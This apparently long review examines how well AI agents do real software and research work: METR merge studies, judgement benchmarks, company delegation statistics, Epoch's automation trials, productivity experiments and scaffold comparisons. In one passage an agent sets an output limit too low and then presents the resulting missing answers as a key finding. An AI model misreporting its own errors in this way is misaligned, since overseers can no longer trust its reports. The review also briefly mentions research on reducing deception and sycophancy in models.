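METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two methods on the same 18 tasks, taken from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests. It passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

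METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and looked for five kinds of fault. They judged none of the attempts ready to merge into the project's official code.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
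| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems of quality, such as verbose code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Except in the first row, attempts that passed the tests had about as many faults as those that failed. Four passing attempts are too few to establish this, but there is no sign here that working code is also well documented or tidy.

One task called for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed the developers' thorough tests, but it was longer than the developer's version, made unnecessary checks, and ignored an existing function that counts visible characters. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make it usable. The average estimate for the four attempts that passed was 26 minutes, a third of the time the original developers spent on an average task. These are rough guesses by people who had not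 written the original code.

In another task, the agent had to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's function returned the list afterwards, while the developer's returned nothing. Neither the instructions nor the tests settled which was right.

The faults seem to have different causes. METR instructed the agent to run the project's formatting checks, yet most attempts still had formatting or typing errors. The instruction was clear, and a program could have caught most of these errors in seconds. Missing documentation is closer to a failure of scoping or discovery, because the prompt included nothing about documentation and the agent had to infer from neighbouring files that it was expected.

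The agent's 38% is fairly close to the 50% that METR's time-horizon curve gives this model on one-hour tasks. So the programming itself was probably no harder than in METR's suite, and the extra difficulty came from requirements the tests didn't cover. Both projects have unusually strict standards, though, and the owner of a small private script might have accepted some of the same code.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

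In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) used more tasks, newer models and better-qualified reviewers. The reviewers were four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

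METR mixed the agents' changes with 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers could accept a change or ask for corrections. METR had not asked the agents to write tests, so it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the project had previously accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. These gaps imply that the maintainers accepted just under 40% of the agents' changes that had passed the tests.

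METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 changes. If the true figure were as low as 55%, the adjusted gap would still be about 17 points.

METR also converted both kinds of score into time horizons, using SWE-bench's estimates of how long each repair takes a person:

| Model | Problems on which its change passed the tests, of 95 | 50% time horizon by tests | 50% time horizon by maintainers |
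|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The individual horizon estimates are unstable because SWE-bench contains few long tasks, but the tests gave much longer horizons than human reviewers did for every model after the first. METR also scores its main time-horizon suite automatically, so human review might well shorten those horizons too, by an unknown amount.

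The maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of its improvement came from changes that worked but were still too untidy to accept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed almost as many tests as Sonnet 4.5, but the maintainers judged its code considerably worse.

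METR also asked the maintainers how far each change had got towards being acceptable, and counted anything above 80% as a success. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so fussiness about small details does not explain the gap. The tests were rarely too strict here. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

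METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise a change after comments. METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the complaints about style and project standards. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. There was some sign that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time.

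### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

Choosing the task is a large part of research, whereas a code reviewer starts with a task already chosen. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that require judgement in their November 2026 update, as well as the long software tasks that the new time horizons are based on.

Models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to a Newsroom America article summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR described the work of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article also reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the bar is a minimum standard that a design can meet without being worth running. METR's wording suggests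 a clear improvement over the year, from a low starting point.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had been using such a task since at least September. METR (2026) lists it as Language Model Conceptual Argumentation among the tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, alongside Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) also gave the argument task to Claude Opus 5.5, and traces it to a published set of rated conceptual arguments. No program can prove these ratings right, so a low score shows that a model disagrees with the raters, but not necessarily that it reasons worse than they do.

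METR had seen similar weaknesses when it tested Anthropic's strongest models before their release. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had found two of five key insights. Claude Mythos Preview found four, which METR thought would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. But Mythos Preview was poor at telling good ideas from bad, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, according to *METR*, a web page summarising the assessment.

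In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Misreading an instruction will often make an agent fail a test, which lowers its score, whereas an agent that chooses a poor measure can keep improving on it without ever finding out that the result is of little use.

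METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows the same pattern. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly and information from Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from another test, which also suggest that AI cannot yet fully automate this research and development.

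These observations come from small numbers of runs, and METR did not vary one factor at a time. They can't show how often poor judgement spoils a project, or how often human researchers make the same mistakes.

### Ten measurable failures and 92 pairs of proposals

Two studies from August 2026 illustrate how much can depend on having something to measure. Both are about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

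In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), agents at Anthropic worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to judge research rather than do it. The models picked the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

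With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. The best model may therefore have had little or no ability to predict the experts' choices, particularly since the best of several models guessing at random will usually score above 50%. The human figure is above the whole interval.

Three newer models did no better in November, although they were far ahead of their predecessors on mathematics and software. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reports two scores near chance and one below it. A score a few points below 50% would not mean that a model systematically prefers bad research, because luck alone often moves a result on 92 pairs by five points.

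The studies don't contradict each other. In the first, people had already picked the ten faults and found ways to measure them. An agent that can measure its results needs much less judgement at the start, because it can try a weak idea, see that it does nothing and move on. In TASTE, a model has to decide which proposal is better without trying either. This ability matters most in expensive research, where a team can afford to pursue only one.

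The contrast still doesn't isolate measurement as the cause. In one study agents produced methods, while in the other models compared written plans, and the human comparison groups also had different jobs. A cleaner experiment would give agents the TASTE proposals and the means to run small trials of each, then check whether their choices improved.

### A separate ability, or one that is hard to reward?

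Judgement may be a distinct ability that doesn't come with skill at programming or mathematics. Alternatively, models may be able to learn it much as they learned to program, but developers have had no good way to reward it. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as when a researcher picks a new direction.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers, but warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark with a set-up that recent training has not focused on, although the data were limited. This suggests that models improve fastest at what developers train them on, but it doesn't show how much they would improve at judgement if developers trained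 them on it.

Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions, which supports the second reading because deciding what to ask is a form of judgement. However, they had planted the gaps themselves and knew which questions were relevant, and no such answer key exists for research proposals.

For code, a good deal of evidence supports the second reading. A program can check formatting, and a maintainer can write down many of a project's other standards, so developers could reward both. Code quality also improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while test scores barely changed. For research, the evidence leaves the question open. METR's evaluation designers improved within a year, but the TASTE scores did not.

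METR suggested in 2025 that language models might act as judges and supply the missing rewards. If they could do this reliably, the gap between tests and human review would be less of a lasting barrier. Suppose a judge compares two proposals and gives 1 to the one it prefers and 0 to the other. If the judge always agrees with the experts, the better proposal earns 1 point more. If it agrees 60% of the time, like the best model on TASTE, the better proposal earns 0.6 on average and the worse one 0.4, a difference of 0.2. A model trained on such rewards would learn slowly and would also pick up whatever irrelevant features the judge favors.

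Human judges would help only partly. At 77% agreement, the difference in the same calculation is 0.54, and each judgement takes an expert's time. The experts' disagreements also limit how well anyone can measure judgement. On TASTE, a person disagrees with the experts' label on nearly one pair in four, so even a model with excellent judgement could not be expected to score close to 100%.

The maintainers in the merge study disagreed with their own projects' past decisions on about a third of the human-written changes. But they rated those changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Much of the disagreement was therefore about final details. Standards also seemed to differ between projects. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, however, so its larger gap may reflect that person's strictness.

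A change in reviewers can look like a change in the models. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

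## What happens when agents do real jobs?

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks. At work, people decide what to hand to an agent, often correct it partway through, and judge whether the result is good enough. Records of such work are the best evidence of how useful agents are, but weaker evidence of what limits them, because nobody varies one factor at a time in an ordinary job.

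### OpenAI's study of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
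|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the basic method, which the company updated for the November study. An AI agent classified past sessions as successes or failures. OpenAI grouped the sessions by the estimated time a human would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It counted everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

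Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and the agent succeeds on 23 of those, or 46%. Its success rate on all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. The tasks with clear outcomes are also probably the ones with a test or a number to check, so the published rates may over-represent work with good feedback.

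A task that an agent doesn't finish alone can still succeed with human help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents finished unaided would be less than half of all successes, so the total success rate would be above 70%. This is a rough guess because the two reports used different methods.

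OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. An agent that completes 60% of debugging tasks and 20% of design tasks would see its overall success rate rise from 23% to 46% if debugging grew from 8% to 65% of its work, even if the agent never improved. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, especially since models also improved on fixed benchmarks, but a smaller one could explain part of the actual rise.

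The bias could also be in the opposite direction if people become more ambitious as agents improve. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start of 2026 and the middle of the year. If OpenAI's researchers also started to delegate harder work within each time band, the table understates how much agents improved.

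### Does the kind of task matter more than its length?

Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers. This 54-point gap is much larger than the 11-point gap between the two time bands in October.

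Task length could still explain some of the gap, since a typical monitoring request might take a person a few minutes and a typical serving job several days. But for length alone to explain a fall in the success rate from 79% to 25%, a task would have to be about 39 times as long, based on a curve of METR's type drawn through the two October figures. The kind of task therefore probably also matters a good deal.

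An agent monitoring a training run gets steady feedback from the measurements as they arrive. Monitoring may also be easier to score well on, because if nine out of ten runs are healthy, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 90% of the time. Code that serves a model has to fit into a large existing system, run fast and leave the model's answers unchanged. An agent could fail at this because it missed a dependency, misunderstood a requirement or wrote slow code, and a success rate doesn't show which.

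OpenAI's staff also say that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The agents must be finding at least some of the local facts they need, perhaps because a broken experiment usually leaves error messages and the agent can rerun it to test a repair. That fits Douglas's view of feedback, though the evidence is anecdotal.

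Agents did much less to decide what the research should be. In the September report, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of their output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November study criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

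The researchers still value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In October, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. The Rundown AI points out that running time measures activity, not the quality of the results.

### Three companies, three measures

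According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. To count as leading a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised.

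| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finished without intervention | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution | About 12% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led under supervision | 26% |

The companies measured different things, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's agents are nearly four times as independent as Google's. OpenAI counted only the tasks that people chose to delegate. Google counted code changes, regardless of size. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they would take a person, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

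Google's 88% is especially hard to interpret as evidence about agents' limits because it doesn't separate the reasons developers step in. A developer might tell the agent which of two designs the team prefers (missing scope), point it to the right configuration file (missing context) or rewrite an ugly function (poor quality). All three changes would count as needing a human, as would a change that the agent could have finished alone if the developer hadn't stepped in early.

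To learn more from their existing records, the companies could take runs in which a person stepped in once, add that person's message to the original request, and run the task again without help. If agents then succeeded, the missing information had stopped them. Sorting the messages into facts, changes of goal and reports of mistakes would show whether context, scope or feedback mattered most. This would be an oracle experiment on real work, although some corrections would make sense only after the agent had made the mistake.

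### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models as agents on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, Epoch listed the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. An agent had to meet all of them before Epoch would consider handing over the task.

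In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back on every task. In November, Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the employee standard, even though the first two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

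An all-or-nothing standard is hard to meet. If a task had ten independent requirements and an agent met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. It would need to meet each one 93% of the time to have an even chance of producing acceptable work. Bricken's argument about "nines of reliability" is similar, but it applies to steps rather than requirements. The agents' mistakes in October weren't random, though, because the agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

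One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The agent had feedback, since it could see that answers were missing, but it drew the wrong conclusion. More feedback of the same kind would probably not have helped, but a reviewer might have caught the mistake by asking about the limit.

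Another task was to design a graphic in Epoch's style. Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Missing context is an unlikely explanation, because the agent had many examples to follow. It either couldn't infer the style from them or couldn't tell that its own chart departed from it, and both are problems of quality or judgement. The same weakness may explain why agents suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

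Epoch's score also understates progress because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate the job, AI failed every task. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents can do, the remaining ones will always look hard.

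### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article quotes early results of 2.5% of projects completed for the best agent and 1.7% for GPT-5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is one of the fastest improvements on any test of paid work, but the best agent still fails on most projects.

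The comment also reports that in 45.6% of the early failures the work was below professional standard, such as a poor illustration or an amateurish video, and in another 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed. A missing or damaged file could have several causes, including an agent that never checked its own output, and in some cases a simple program that opened each file would have caught the problem. Success rates are now much higher, so the remaining failures may have quite different causes.

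### Do agents save people time?

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a task that would take a researcher three hours. If writing the request and checking the result take 30 minutes in total, and the researcher has to do the whole task after a failure, the average time is 30 minutes plus 54% of three hours. That is about 127 minutes, or 53 minutes less than doing the task without the agent. Delegation saves time on average as long as the request and the check take less than 83 minutes in total.

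The calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure. Checking can take a long time when work looks finished but isn't, and the maintainers in METR's merge study rejected many changes that had passed the automatic tests. Finding out whether agents save time therefore requires experiments with people.

In METR's first developer productivity experiment, which collected data between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explain why METR could not simply repeat the study.

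METR started a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. An increasing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. If a developer runs three jobs side by side and all finish within 90 minutes, each could be recorded as taking up to 90 minutes, although the developer spent an average of only 30 on each. Becker and colleagues considered the new data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

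METR then tried several indirect methods. A study by Amy Deng, listed in METR's *Notes*, used 5,305 records of METR technical staff's work with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on the productivity gain. In another note, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

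The overall speed-up from faster coding depends on how much of the work is coding. If coding took half of a researcher's time and agents made it eight times as fast, the same work would take 56% as long, a speed-up of 1.8. If coding took a quarter of the time, the speed-up would be only 1.3. Kwa's estimate is higher partly because people do more of an activity when it takes less time. But some of the extra code may be of little value, and we can't tell how much from the amount of code alone.

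METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids some of the earlier trial's problems. Participants could not choose a task that suited AI, because they all worked on the same one, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. No one had to give up AI either, since METR randomly gave each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time.

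Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because METR assigned the models at random, this is better evidence than a comparison between people who chose their own tools. But the study compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how either would compare with working without AI. Success was measured by the script's running time, so participants and agents could see immediately whether a change helped. The gain might be smaller in work without such a precise measure.

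No recent trial directly contradicts the 2025 finding of a slowdown. The later evidence all points towards larger benefits, but METR's best-controlled result from 2026 concerns a different question.

### Are real horizons only minutes long?

Ramez Naam argues that agents' horizons at an 80% success rate are only minutes long on internal work at OpenAI and Google. In Naam's comparison, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, and those from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times as long. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work.

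An 80% threshold makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI's published rates are enough for a rough calculation at 50% as well. Assume that the typical task in each band lasts 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the geometric means of the limits, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
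| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The same figures suggest slow or fast progress depending on the success rate used. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal progress was far slower than the forecasts. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months on METR's chart. These estimates are rough, because each curve is fitted to only two percentages and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest task in either band. The changing mix of tasks also affects them.

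The contrast arises because agents' odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. A flat curve suggests that something other than length causes many failures. One candidate is requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam also discusses. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. If one request in five were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the tasks. METR removes such tasks from its suite, but they come up in ordinary work. Vague requests would have a similar effect.

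The hours on the two scales may also mean different things. METR times people who are new to a project, and on one set of repairs these newcomers took up to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's estimates may be for a researcher who already knows the company's code. The 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is about one eighteenth of the 40-hour working week that METR's newer tasks imply for the best models. Familiarity with the code could explain much or even all of that gap if OpenAI's estimates are for an insider, but none of it if they are for a newcomer.

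Naam's internal figures use the same units as METR's horizons, but the tasks, the estimates of human time and the way of judging success all differ. Naam also had to estimate the benchmark horizons indirectly. The ratio of 33 therefore does not measure how much METR's chart exaggerates.

Still, agents with access to OpenAI's own systems finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and converting the hours differently would not change that. OpenAI could find out how much of the shortfall comes from messier work by having contractors attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks and timing them as METR does.

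### Faster progress at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. METR studied internal results for released and unreleased models, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so an advance that used to take a year would now take a little over six months.

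METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the effects of the causes add up, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. But this was not a controlled experiment, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved over the same months without Claude.

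The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

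Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

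Naam and METR are measuring different things, so both could be right. Naam asks how long a task an agent can finish alone, while METR asks how fast a company's models improve when skilled people work with agents all day. Those people choose the problems, clarify the requests and throw away bad results. An agent that still needs help with scope and judgement can speed up research if its users can provide that help with little effort. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, leaving an engineer only to decide whether to put it into use.

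We can also learn little from METR's result about work that is hard to check, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, which might have shown where its agents still depend on people.

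## Can memory, tools or further training remove the limits?

When a researcher corrects an agent, the correction usually lasts only until the session ends, which was Patel's main complaint in the May 2025 interview. Patel argued that people improve because each mistake changes them a little, whereas a model can become well informed mid-session and then lose everything it has learned.

Bricken asked whether users were giving the model enough context, or the tools to fetch it. People also need more help than they remember. A first-time Photoshop user, for example, will probably look for a video of somebody else using it. Douglas thought models would become excellent at Patel's work if somebody built a feedback loop for it, but no product offered one. Products instead kept text notes on what a user wanted and added them to the prompt. He left open whether such notes would be enough or whether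 developers would have to change the model's weights for each user.

### What each remedy does

Suppose the shop in Auckland uses the same agent for a year. After the invoice repair, the agent could note in a file that the monthly sales report depends on the shared date function, and the scaffold could add that file to the prompt for later jobs. Such notes make up for weak memory because the agent doesn't have to rediscover what it learned, but only if it writes down what later jobs will need.

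Compaction helps within one long job, but each summary may drop a detail. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it has only a 48% chance of surviving seven. OpenAI has added an experimental alternative to compaction in Codex for GPT-6 Astra. The agent keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit. It can recover lost details this way, but only if it realizes that something is missing.

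Several agents can also share a job, typically with one agent planning and assigning parts to the others, each with its own context window. This eases the memory limit, and an agent that checks the others' work may catch step errors. But each agent has only the information the others pass on, so a fact such as the sales report's dependence on the date function can fail to reach the agent that needs it.

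A developer can also keep training the model after release on the results of its own jobs, usually by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. The agent might then habitually check what else uses a function, without needing a note. This addresses know-how and repeated discovery, but it requires a reliable sign of which jobs went well. Douglas warned that a user's thumbs-up can be a terrible signal. Douglas sometimes closed a suggestion from Claude that was 90% right and copied out the useful part, which a training program could wrongly count as a rejection.

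Training on longer tasks before release should make an agent better in general at planning and recovering from mistakes, but the agent can't learn the facts of one shop that way. Even with these remedies, it wouldn't know whether to correct invoices already sent unless the owner had settled a similar question before.

### Keeping the reasoning between moves

ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. Agents have to work out the rules by trying moves, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the benchmark's scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000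 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old text. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. These are the scores at maximum reasoning effort:

| Model and set of games | Standard scaffold | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
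| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9% on OpenAI's launch page comes from a lower effort setting, at which Astra scored 54.8% in the standard scaffold. Keeping the reasoning between moves also cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from $26,098 to $17,332, probably because the model no longer had to work out the game again before each move.

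The model and the games stayed the same within each row, and the new arrangement gave the model no hints about the games, so the deletions must have lowered both models' scores. Neither organization reports separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The result is also relevant to Douglas's question about notes. In the standard scaffold, Astra could choose which notes to carry forward. ARC Prize found them unusually precise, with a shorthand for object positions, controls and plans of several moves. Astra still scored 36 points lower than when it kept its full reasoning, so a model's own notes can evidently leave out a lot of useful information even within a single game. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It considers the standard scaffold fairer for comparing developers and believes a future general AI should be able to manage with its own notes.

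### Swapping one scaffold for another

Most working scaffolds differ less than these two. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two commercial scaffolds with the ones METR normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, the simplest, is the basic agent loop. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts, and their developers tuned them for their own models.

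METR recalculated the time horizons many times from random resamples of the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the result. Claude Code and Codex were at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for users who check in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond.

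*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds. It added a control that earlier comparisons lacked by running the same model in the same scaffold again. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified three of the models solved in each run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
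| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

No scaffold was best for every model. On these 45 tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Some combinations of model and scaffold did show real effects. On a larger set of tasks, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue replies that hit the output limit. Scaffolds had a bigger effect on cost, which differed by under 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

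*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open models on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The model's share would probably have been larger if the three models had differed more in ability.

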